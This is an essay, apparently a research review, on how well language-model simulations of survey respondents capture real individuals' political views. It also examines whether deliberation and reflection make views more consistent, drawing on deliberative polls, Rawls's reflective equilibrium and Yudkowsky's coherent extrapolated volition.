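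They also tested two approaches that learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. One fine-tuned an open Qwen model, training it further on those answers. The other used gradient-boosted decision trees, a statistical method that combines many small yes-or-no rules without a language model. Correlations in the table are scaled so that the human level is 1. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the share of the gap that Park and colleagues say fine-tuning closed.

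| Basis of the simulation | Answers matching the person | Correlation between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 2.83 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 1.48 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 1.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 2.01 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 1.74 |
| Fine-tuned, demographics only | 62.2% | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | about 1.5 |
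| Decision trees, survey answers and demographics | 72.6% | 1.45 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

Real information about a person improved both the correlations and the accuracy of the individual copies, but one sometimes improved without the other. The one-paragraph self-descriptions that participants wrote gave some of the loosest correlations and the worst accuracy. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, the same problem that Bang and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on demographics alone loosened the correlations about as much as the interviews and surveys did, but it hardly improved the individual copies.

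Fine-tuning had mixed results in earlier experiments. It made Ziaei's simulated people more accurate but less varied, and it made Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers disagree even less. Park and colleagues' results suggest that variation falls because a model trained on a sample mostly learns the sample's typical answers when it lacks information that distinguishes one person from another.

Park and colleagues compared each simulation built from interviews and surveys with one given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The two gave different answers 31% of the time, and in 64% of those cases the richer simulation matched the real person. So on about 20% of all answers, the richer simulation was right and the demographic one was wrong. The demographic simulation was wrong on about 40% of all answers, which means the richer one recovered roughly half of the ways in which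 people differed from their profile. Unlike departures drawn at random, these recovered views are ones the person being simulated actually holds.

Simulated people were still more ideologically consistent than real people when the simulations drew on two-hour interviews. The average correlation between participants' attitudes and their own ideology was 0.26 for real participants, 0.57 for simulations based only on demographics, and 0.38 for simulations based on interviews and surveys.

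Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after designing the study and collecting the data. The code and overall results are public, and other academics can apply for access to the survey answers and simulated responses, but not the interviews.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Companies use the term "digital twin" for a model that imitates a specific person based on detailed records. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of these twins on new material. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to 19 new studies, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes. These ranged from willingness to share a news article to attitudes towards hiring by algorithm.

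| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average correlation with the real person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.197 | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.001 | 0.629 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Noise in the human answers can't explain a correlation this low. If those answers had a reliability of 0.7, a twin that perfectly predicted everyone's stable opinion would reach a correlation of about 0.84. Correlations were even lower on political outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried other models, other temperatures and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these people's earlier answers, and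 the highest correlation was 0.232.

On average, the twins' answers were about twice as far from those of the people they were copying (0.252) as from those of demographics-only personas (0.132). Two simulations from the same model will resemble each other partly because both lack the noise in human answers. Even so, giving each twin 500 of a person's answers changed its responses surprisingly little.

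Peng and colleagues' results probably differ from Park and colleagues' more because of the questions than because of the technology. Peng and colleagues' twins were given information about personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, then tested on quite different subjects. Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys covered much the same subjects as their test, and for about half of the questions, the interview contained either the answer or some basis for inferring it. In Park and colleagues' games played for real money, the richer simulations were no more accurate than the demographic ones. Simulators seem able to carry over what a person has told them about a subject, but little beyond that.

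Simulated people can give plausible individual answers but still vary too little as a group. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) compared personas based on real Amazon reviewers' histories with the reviewers themselves. The personas ranked products well, but together they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real preferences. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a similar problem in a survey of 996 Americans by the research company Prolific. Adding interview transcripts to the personas halved the loss of variety, but the totals were still less accurate than the model's direct estimates, made without simulating anyone. Having each persona give probabilities for all the options, instead of one answer, cut the error by 35% to 48%.

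### Simulators without a language model

Statistical methods do surprisingly well at both tasks. For simulating a realistic public, the obvious alternative is the Gaussian copula. It gives each simulated person a number for each question. The numbers for each question follow a bell curve, and they are correlated across questions in the way real answers are. The method then converts the numbers into answers in the same proportions as in the real data. If 30% of real people oppose a policy, the lowest 30% of numbers on that question become "oppose".

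On Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage score, where a second human sample gets about 1, the copula scored 1.04 on the World Values Survey and 1.09 on the American National Election Studies. The best language models scored 1.13 and 1.18, even after their totals were adjusted. No change of temperature, model, reasoning effort or prompt that the researchers tried brought a language model down to the copula's level. The comparison favors the copula, because they fitted it to the same respondents they then scored it against. Its scores are best read as showing what someone could achieve with real answers to every question, and someone who has those answers may not need a simulated public. The copula's simulated people, like Bang and colleagues' personas, aren't copies of real individuals.

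In simulating specific individuals, Park and colleagues' decision trees were almost exactly as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 (72.6% against 72.8%) and produced more realistic correlations. But they needed about 840 other people's answers to each question they predicted. Their accuracy fell to 66.9% with 100 people's answers and to 57.6% with 25, which is worse than giving everyone the most common answer. Claude didn't need other people's answers, so a language model is most useful for questions that hardly anyone has answered yet.

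The trees are also a useful benchmark for excess consistency. Their answers were 1.45 times as correlated as people's, and partisan stereotypes from internet text can't be the cause. Best guesses leave out the personal part of each answer, so even a good simulator that tries to get each answer right will make people somewhat too consistent. Answers from the simulations based on interviews, surveys or both were 1.2 to 1.4 times as correlated as the trees' answers, and those from the demographic simulations were about 2 times as correlated. Drawing each answer at random, in line with the predictor's uncertainty, would weaken the correlations but would give Ruth some opinions she doesn't hold.

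### How one person's views fit together

None of these studies tested whether a simulation reproduces how a particular person's attitudes fit together. Park and colleagues matched answers to individuals one question at a time and measured correlations only across the whole sample. Peng and colleagues compared people with their twins on each outcome separately. Kumagae and Kaneko used complete sets of answers but compared each real person with whichever simulated person was nearest.

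The gap matters because a mixture of views is harder to recover than a single view. If a simulation reproduces half of a person's departures from their profile, and its success on each is independent of the others, it will get both answers in an unusual pair right only a quarter of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some people reveal more about themselves than others. Researchers could measure it with Park and colleagues' data by taking each participant's pairs of atypical answers, keeping those the participant gave both times, and counting how often the simulation gives both answers.

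That test measures only static constraint. To test dynamic constraint, a researcher would have to give the real Ruth and the simulated one the same reason to change one view, then see whether the same other views changed in both.

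## When real people deliberate, do their views become more consistent?

Excess consistency in simulated people would matter less if reflection made real people more consistent. A simulated Democrat who takes the party's side on every issue might then resemble a real Democrat who had thought carefully about those issues. Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, but researchers have surveyed people before and after days of organised discussion. One such event brought the parties closer together on heavily contested American issues, whereas giving simulated people their party's position on every issue pushes the parties apart. It is less clear whether discussion also makes people's views on different issues more closely connected.

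### Three ways to become more consistent

Deliberation could strengthen the correlations between views on different issues across a population, move people towards their party's positions, or align their policy views with their stated values. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a Republican named Grace opposes abortion, supports the death penalty, and says that what matters most to her is that nobody takes a human life. If discussion leads her to oppose the death penalty, her policy views will fit her stated value better, but she will have moved away from her party. If many people did the same, views on abortion would predict views on the death penalty less well than before. Correlations between views can also strengthen for reasons other than party, for instance if people on both sides realize that their views on public spending have consequences for their views on taxes.

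### America in One Room

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for a weekend of discussion, and then survey them again. Analysts have mostly studied how the totals for each question changed. Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, pointed out that constraint had received little attention, and examined whether the associations between attitude questions changed during five British polls from the 1990s. Their article directly addresses the first kind of change, unlike the better-known studies of deliberation.

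In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studied the second kind. Their event, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received balanced arguments on 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They did not have to reach agreement, and they rated the proposals privately from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over about the same period, but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

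Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, before deliberating, at least 15% of one party chose one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party chose the opposite end. In each party, a majority of the members who took a position, including those at the ends, were also on their party's side of the scale. The table shows the average gap between the two parties' mean ratings.

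| Subject (number of polarized proposals) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration (5) | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment (6) | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes (7) | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care (5) | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy (3) | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The control group's views hardly moved. After allowing for its small changes, the parties came significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, counting one where both ended up in favour. The control group is especially important for judging people who began at 0 or 10, because they can only move inwards and random error alone would make them look more moderate the second time. Even after this adjustment, the two extremes moved significantly closer on all 26 proposals.

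Republicans accounted for most of the change. On 20 proposals, their average rating shifted away from their party's side. Their support for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats' changes were more mixed. They moved further towards their own side on 15 proposals, though by less than 0.2 points on seven of these. Their opposition to admitting fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75%. But they turned against some expensive proposals, including a government savings bond for every newborn child, which 62% of them supported beforehand and 21% afterwards.

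A simulator that made every Democrat welcome refugees would therefore have matched some of the real change in views. If it also made every Democrat support the savings bond and every Republican want fewer refugees, its answers would be further from people's views after deliberation than their original answers were. On these issues, deliberation mostly didn't move people toward the partisan template.

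Fishkin and colleagues didn't measure the correlations between issues, and the narrower gap alone doesn't show whether they rose or fell. Suppose the parties are equally large, ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 3 points, and two issues are correlated only through party. Narrowing the gap from 3.9 to 3.0 points on both issues then lowers their correlation from 0.30 to 0.20. But if discussion also reduced that standard deviation to 2.3 points, the correlation would stay at 0.30. It could even rise if members of the same party came to connect the two issues in the same way.

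### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Deliberation can give people's preferences a shared structure even if they still disagree. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied how people rank the options on a single issue. In one of their examples, coal is cheap but dirty, wind power is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. If everyone sees the options in this order, someone who prefers wind will rank gas second and coal last, while someone who prefers coal will do the reverse. A person who ranks coal first, wind second and gas last doesn't fit the order, because they like both ends better than the middle.

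Rankings are single-peaked when everyone's preferences fall away in both directions from a favourite along one shared ordering. In practice some people never fit, so List and colleagues measured proximity to single-peakedness:

*S* = largest number of people whose rankings fit one shared ordering / total number of people

With four options, 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings fit any given ordering, so a public that ranked the options at random would score about a third. A higher score makes majority votes less likely to form a cycle, such as coal beating gas, gas beating wind and wind beating coal.

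List and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. For ten of the issues, they could also compare participants who at the end answered more factual questions correctly with those who answered fewer correctly.

| Public attention to the issue beforehand | *S* before | *S* after | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
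|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues, such as Texas electricity policy) | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (3 issues, all goals for Texas electricity) | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (3 issues, such as the British monarchy) | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on sharing property-tax revenue between towns around New Haven, Connecticut. The options on that issue had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. People's first choices became more divided on nine of the 13 issues, so growing agreement doesn't explain the increases.

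List and colleagues expected little change on prominent issues, since people have usually discussed them already. But structure declined on these issues among the less informed participants. In two of the three cases, the most widely shared ordering had changed, and many of these participants may still have been following the old one.

The analysis mostly had no control groups, but an experiment within the New Haven poll provides some reassurance. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes how half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half discussed the local airport first. List and colleagues found that most or all of the improvement in the structure of each half's preferences on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it.

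This is the best evidence that deliberation organises opinion, but it concerns options within one issue. People could agree completely on how to order energy policies even if their views on energy did not predict their views on abortion. The gains were also largest on obscure subjects, whereas the issues in a partisan template, such as guns and taxes, are among the most discussed in American politics. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that reflection would link people's views across issues as tightly as simulators do.

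### Does giving reasons increase constraint?

Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, measured correlations between issues directly, but tested only one part of deliberation, giving reasons. More than 4,000 people in the UK gave their opinions on six political issues, and half of them first wrote down reasons for their positions.

Giving reasons could be expected to raise constraint in two ways. Someone who defends higher taxes by saying that the poor don't have enough to live on might notice that the same reason applies to unemployment benefits. Thinking longer might also make answers less random, which would strengthen the measured correlations even if no opinion changed. This prediction follows from Zaller's theory that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

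In one sample, the people who gave reasons had marginally more correlated opinions, but the difference didn't appear in a second sample. Giving reasons also had no detectable average effect on how stable people's answers were or how far they disagreed. People may form political opinions quickly and find reasons for them afterwards, in which case asking for the reasons would change little. Writing a few sentences alone takes little reflection, though, and involves no new information and no opponent. Merely justifying their opinions didn't reliably make people more ideologically consistent, but longer reflection might.

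The evidence is weakest on whether deliberation makes people's policy views fit their own values better. *Deliberative distortions*, an analysis of small-group discussions, describes deliberation as helping participants see which policies they should favour given their values and interests, but none of the studies above measured whether it does. Smets and Isernia came closer with EuroPolis, a deliberative poll of European Union citizens. They found that people's standing political leanings played a different role among participants than in a control group, and that the role varied by issue. This doesn't necessarily mean that participants' views fit their values better. To test that, a researcher would have to record people's values before the discussion and check whether those values predicted their policy views more accurately afterwards.

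### How close is a deliberative weekend to reflection?

A weekend of group discussion is a poor substitute for the long, well-informed reflection that philosophers have in mind, and what people conclude may depend on whom they happen to meet. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event and how well they argued for it. When participants engaged each other directly, well-justified arguments consistently predicted changes of opinion, and this kind of persuasion explained more of the change than gains in knowledge did. It is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument, but the same person would have heard different arguments in another group.

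Group pressure seems to be a smaller problem. *Deliberative distortions* covers 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, across 21 deliberative polls. The groups didn't routinely converge on a single view, drift to an extreme or follow their more advantaged members.

The participants are also unusual because they agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers. A control group can show that the event changed them, but not how it would change people who would refuse the invitation. Some effects of America in One Room faded afterwards, although participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later. The organisers chose balanced materials and mixed groups because they expected these to reduce polarization. The same people might have become more polarized after months of reading alone or talking only to fellow partisans.

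### Can models simulate a change of mind?

Even if real deliberation doesn't lead people to the partisan template, two recent comparisons with real people suggest that current methods can't reliably correct a simulator's inaccurate starting views by simulating deliberation.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated it again. Six models then simulated each participant's second rating using the same comments, the participant's first rating and familiarity with the topic, and a persona covering demographics and personality.

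| Model | Average bias (person minus simulation) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the first column, so GPT-5-Mini could have the smallest bias and the second-largest errors. The spread of simulated ratings also differed significantly from the human spread for all six models, mostly because the models gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

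The models relied heavily on being given each person's first rating. When Pohl and colleagues withheld that rating and had the models predict it from the rest of the persona, none produced a realistic spread of starting views, and all six also got the second ratings wrong on average. Removing demographics, personality or both from the personas made no consistent difference in the three models they tested this way. A model can therefore look fairly good at simulating reflection when much of its accuracy comes from the first rating it was given.

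Real people also kept their original view more often than simulated people did, but moved further when they changed it. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had no relation to the participants' own rankings. Some models also reacted to wording that didn't affect how real people changed their minds. In Gemini's simulation, people who saw a statement in favour of universal basic income lowered their support by 0.54 points, while those who saw a statement against it lowered theirs by only 0.05. Among real people, the drops were 0.43 and 0.36 points.

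Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when models simulate people seeing each other's opinions, in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They had 12 open models simulate 341 participants in an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Participants rated a statement, saw other people's ratings, and could then change their own. The correlation between simulated and real first ratings was at most 0.31. In 11 of the 12 models, simulated people moved towards others' ratings more predictably than real people did, and the difference was significant in eight.

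Conformity among the models would be a serious fault in a simulated deliberation. Real groups don't routinely converge, but simulated ones might do so because the models conform to the other participants' views. Dissenting views could then disappear even if no one had offered a good argument against them.

Neither experiment measured correlations between issues, so neither shows whether simulated discussion would make a simulated person's views more or less consistent. Both show errors that could build up over a longer process, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Even if a simulation begins with someone's real opinions, its second round begins with the model's version of them, and by the tenth round the model may be working from views the person never held.

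## Does reflection on a person's values have to start from their inconsistencies?

If a simulation starts from views a person never held, the obvious fix is to start from the person's real views, though not all of them are a suitable basis for reflection. Real views include prejudices, half-formed guesses and answers given just to finish an interview. Philosophers who ask what a person would value on reflection exclude some of these but keep the person's own judgments, including ones that conflict, because much of reflection consists of dealing with those conflicts. A party's standard set of positions contains different conflicts, so reflecting on it doesn't address the person's own.

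### The judgments that Rawls would accept

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1951) modeled a way to test moral principles on the logic of evidence. Logicians collect sensible people's judgments about what to believe and look for rules that would produce those judgments. Rawls proposed doing the same with judgments about whose interests should take priority when they conflict.

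Rawls began by choosing the judges. They need only ordinary intelligence, but they must know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, stay open to changing their minds and allow for their own biases. They must also imagine other people's interests as carefully as if those interests were their own. He refused to choose judges by the principles they accept, since their judgments then couldn't test those principles. He also set seven conditions for what he called a considered judgment, and few survey answers would meet them all.

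| Condition for a considered judgment | A typical answer to a policy survey |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding either way | Usually passes, because answers are confidential |
| The judge doesn't stand to gain | Depends on the person: a millionaire fails on taxing millionaires |
| The case is a real conflict of interests | Usually fails, because the question is about policy in general |
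| Careful inquiry came first, with a hearing for everyone concerned | Usually fails |
| The judge feels certain | Varies, and many surveys don't ask |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times and places | Fails on any seriously disputed issue |
| The judge didn't reach it by consciously applying ethical principles | Usually passes, but fails for someone applying a doctrine |

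The strictest requirement is agreement among competent people. Rawls thought it unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment that such people dispute, so everyone's views on abortion would be excluded. This requirement suits his purpose of finding principles for settling conflicts between people, but it is less suited to studying one person's values, because a disputed view may be among the most important things about that person.

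In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed the method into what he called reflective equilibrium. A person compares considered judgments with general principles, revises whichever seems less credible when they clash, and continues until they fit. He still wanted to filter out judgments with "irregularities and distortions", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Reflective Equilibrium*. But he no longer excluded judgments reached by applying principles, according to the course notes *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007). In the wide version of the method, which the encyclopedia treats as standard, the person also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

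In a 1979 article, the philosopher Norman Daniels described wide reflective equilibrium as a fit among considered judgments, principles and background theories, such as theories about what people are like. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003), presents the method as an everyday practice in which people check a moral judgment against their beliefs about similar cases and about wider moral and factual questions.

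All these filters remove judgments, and none adds one that the person doesn't hold. A simulator that replaces a Democrat's opposition to abortion with the party's position does add one, so it is doing something different from Rawls, not just applying a stricter filter.

### Extrapolating from Fred

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) started instead from the question of what a very powerful AI should try to do. He proposed that it do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

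In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing. That conclusion depends on the conflict between Fred's hatred and his moral beliefs, and on his own wish about which should win, neither of which would appear in a list of his opinions on public issues.

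Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to start from a lot of information about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain or an approximate model of his mind. He also warns that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it one, since someone could use the term even after replacing Fred with a potted plant and interpreting the waving of its leaves. A partisan template represents a voter far better than a plant does, but we still need to check whether a process that starts from the template extrapolates that voter's values.

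Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the outcome is, "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle are too great, he wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He is even more cautious about people helping each other. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

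### Joan and her party's package

Joan, a hypothetical Democrat, opposes legal abortion, favours high taxes on the rich and wants fewer gun laws. These views don't contradict each other, and conflicts appear only when she gives her reasons for them.

She opposes abortion because she believes a fetus is a human life that can't protect itself. She favours high taxes because her father put off seeing a doctor he couldn't afford, and she thinks people with plenty owe something to people in need. She wants fewer gun laws because the nearest police station is forty minutes away and she thinks people are entitled to defend themselves.

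When Joan applies each reason to the other issues, she finds conflicts with her views. If the law may restrict a pregnant woman's choices to protect a life, it can presumably restrict gun owners too, since some of their guns will kill children. She might accept a law that makes people lock up their guns. She might instead distinguish abortion, which she sees as always ending a life, from owning a gun, which rarely does. Or she might still believe that abortion is wrong but come to doubt that a ban is the right response.

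Joan's reason for taxing the rich also bears on abortion. She asks rich people for money they would hardly miss, but an abortion ban would take far more from a pregnant woman who may be poor. Joan could stop supporting the ban, or she could conclude that a society that requires the birth owes the mother medical care, childcare and an income. Her opposition to abortion would then give her another reason to support the taxes.

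She also trusts the government to spend her neighbours' money but not to protect her home. These views may not conflict, since the government might be good at making payments but slow to respond when someone needs protection.

Suppose a simulator is given only the fact that Joan is a Democrat. It makes her support legal abortion, high taxes and strict gun laws for the usual reasons: a woman's control over her own body, fairness and public safety. The simulated Joan can reflect on her values too. If control over her body matters so much, she might wonder why she shouldn't control the means of defending it. She can reply that guns endanger other people, and she can say this without changing her view on abortion because she doesn't regard a fetus as another person.

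But the simulated Joan never faces the decisions that reveal the most about the real Joan. She has no reason to ask what a ban would oblige society to do for mothers, because she doesn't want a ban. She already wanted a law on locking guns away, so accepting one isn't a concession.

The starting point can determine the result, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that only four outlooks survive careful thought and each person adopts the one that requires giving up the least.

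| Outlook | Abortion | Taxes on the rich | Gun laws | Views Joan would have to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic package | legal | high | strict | abortion, guns |
| Republican package | banned | low | loose | taxes |
| Protect the vulnerable | banned | high | strict | guns |
| Leave people alone | legal | low | loose | abortion, taxes |

If *w* is how much she cares about an issue, then

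cost of an outlook = sum of *w* over the issues on which it differs from her starting views

Joan gives up her view on taxes or her view on guns, whichever she cares about less. She ends with the outlook that protects the vulnerable if she gives up her view on guns, and with the Republican package if she gives up her view on taxes. She never ends with the Democratic package, however much she cares about each issue, because protecting the vulnerable always requires her to give up less of what she cares about. The simulated Joan starts with the Democratic package, so she has nothing to give up and stays there.

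Any procedure that changes views only to remove conflicts will leave a consistent set of views unchanged. Reflection could therefore change little for simulated people who are too consistent to begin with. But the calculation leaves out persuasion. A good argument about the moral status of a fetus might convince the real Joan of her party's view, and real people can also invent distinctions that aren't on anyone's list.

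### The argument, step by step

The case for starting from a person's own views, conflicts included, has four steps:

1. Where reflection ends may depend on where it starts.
2. When a person's judgments conflict, the way they resolve the conflict shows which judgment matters more to them, and sometimes uncovers a value they had never put into words.
3. A party package avoids some of those conflicts, but for other people's reasons, or because of an alliance that politicians made long ago.
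4. Reflection that starts from the package can therefore end with values the person wouldn't have reached, and the result will still look well thought out.

The history of party packages and the international surveys described earlier support the third step well. Cases like Fred's and Joan's make the second step plausible, though resolving a conflict may sometimes create a preference instead of revealing one. The first step is the most open to dispute.

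### Would the two Joans end up agreeing?

Perhaps enough reflection would erase the difference between the real Joan and the simulated one. Part of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether bans reduce the number of abortions and whether locked storage prevents accidents, and they would agree about those if they had full information. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, a person who reflected well enough might find them from any starting point.

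If there are no such truths, the two Joans could still disagree after learning all the facts. Both could know everything about fetal development and still differ over how to weigh a fetus against a woman's control of her body. The order in which they learn things may also matter. An argument for gun control might persuade Joan if she hears it before a burglary but not after, and it is hard to say which order is ideal.

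Yudkowsky writes that different initial definitions of volition may lead to different stable results, or may all lead to much the same one. He also thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand moral theory for people to find.

Some critics of reflective equilibrium object mainly that its results depend on the views a person starts with. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could begin with a monstrous considered judgment, follow the method without a mistake, and finish with a monstrous outlook. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the method will lead to moral truth, but for someone who wants to know what a particular person would value, it is a reason to get that person's starting views right.

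Even if convergence happened, it would be of little help in simulating people. If every starting point led to the same values, researchers could start with anyone and wouldn't need thousands of different personas. Convergence might also take longer than the simulation lasts. If each round of reflection closed a tenth of the remaining gap between the two Joans, about 35% of the original gap would be left after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰).

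Partial convergence seems more likely. Hardly anyone would come to value cruelty for its own sake, whatever they read and in whatever order. Researchers could run simulated reflection from several starting points, including the person's real views, and put more trust in conclusions that come up every time. Such agreement would still be weak evidence if one model ran all the simulations, because the model's own biases might produce the same answer from every starting point.

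### When there is nothing behind the answer

Joan has reasons for her views, but many survey respondents may not. If Converse was right about non-attitudes, much of the apparent variety in real people's opinions is noise, and reflection that started from it would start from random answers. The party's position might then be a better guess at the person's values, since the person at least identifies with the party.

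This objection is right about some answers. Low constraint in a survey doesn't prove that many people have interesting inner conflicts, and a simulator that copied every stray answer would be copying mistakes. Rawls's conditions help exclude random answers, which are neither stable nor something a person feels certain about.

Testing for stability is slow, however. In the earlier illustration of Converse's model, fewer than half of the people who give the same answer in two interviews have a real opinion. After five interviews, about 7 people in 20 have given the same answer every time, and 6 of those 7 have a real opinion. Asking for reasons may be quicker, but people can make up reasons as easily as opinions.

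Even when an answer turns out to be empty, the simulator shouldn't necessarily fill the gap with the party's position. Suppose Joan has never thought about taxes and holds only her views on abortion and guns. If the simulator leaves taxes blank, the Republican package in the toy calculation fits both of her views. If it fills in the Democratic view on taxes and gives that view more weight than her view on guns, she will end up protecting the vulnerable, and will have given up her real opinion on guns because of a tax opinion the simulator invented.

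Leaving a blank also avoids overstating what anyone can predict. Joan's view on taxes after reflection may depend heavily on the first good arguments she happens to hear. When people's future choices are this unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep their options open until they decide.

### Is inconsistency just an error?

Some inconsistencies are plainly mistakes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with and less money. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the worry that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy". If the purpose of reflection is to remove such flaws, a simulator that makes people more consistent only does sooner what they would have done by reflecting.

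Rawls agreed that reflection should correct people's judgments. In one of his examples, people blame others for their bad character, yet also accept that nobody deserves moral condemnation for traits they would have had no matter what they chose. When someone shows them the conflict, they often decide that the blame was mistaken. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out what had caused the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias.

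But people could also restore consistency by keeping the blame and rejecting the rule, and logic doesn't determine which to give up. Rawls's test is to have competent people consider the two together and see which seems wrong to them. Nobody can apply that test to a simulated person who never blamed anyone.

Reflective equilibrium takes more than consistency, according to the philosophers Baumberger and Brun, who study its role in understanding a subject. A person's initial commitments must be balanced against goals that favour changing them, and enough of the final commitments must have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. Joan's party package could be perfectly coherent and still fail both requirements for her, because it ignores her initial commitments and she doesn't find its position on abortion credible.

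The package is idiosyncratic too, because historical accident shaped much of it, just as her father's illness and the distance to the police station shaped much of what Joan believes. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends the method, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so there is little choice but to appeal to human judgment. A partisan template also relies on human judgment, but mostly that of people other than Joan.

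People who have removed the conflicts in their own views also needn't resemble loyal partisans. One person may reconcile their views on taxes and guns by distrusting the police, and another by trusting the state with both, so across the population, views on one issue could still be a poor predictor of views on the other. Professional philosophers spend their careers looking for inconsistencies, yet most of their views are only weakly correlated with each other.

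Simulating people as too consistent could give their views too much influence. Under one rule that Yudkowsky considers, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He treats the rule as provisional, but any rule that gives clear preferences more weight would have the same problem with simulated people. When a real Democrat has mixed feelings about abortion, the simulated one has a clear position, which would count for more than the real person's view.

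### Do the errors cancel out?

Joan's simulator might be wrong about her and still be useful for a whole country. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out once his method had taken in many people's judgments on many kinds of case. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on agreement between people. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits it to things that most existing people would predictably want after extrapolation.

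Errors cancel well only if they are independent. If each simulated person's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two people correlate at *ρ*, then the error in the average of *n* people has variance

σ² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

If the errors for 1,000 people are independent, the typical error in the average is about 3% of the typical error for one person. If the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.2, it is about 45%, and adding more people barely reduces it. A template that gives everyone in a party the same wrong view produces this kind of correlated error.

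Some shared errors cancel between the parties, so the totals for each question can still be right before reflection. But that doesn't guarantee they will be right afterward.

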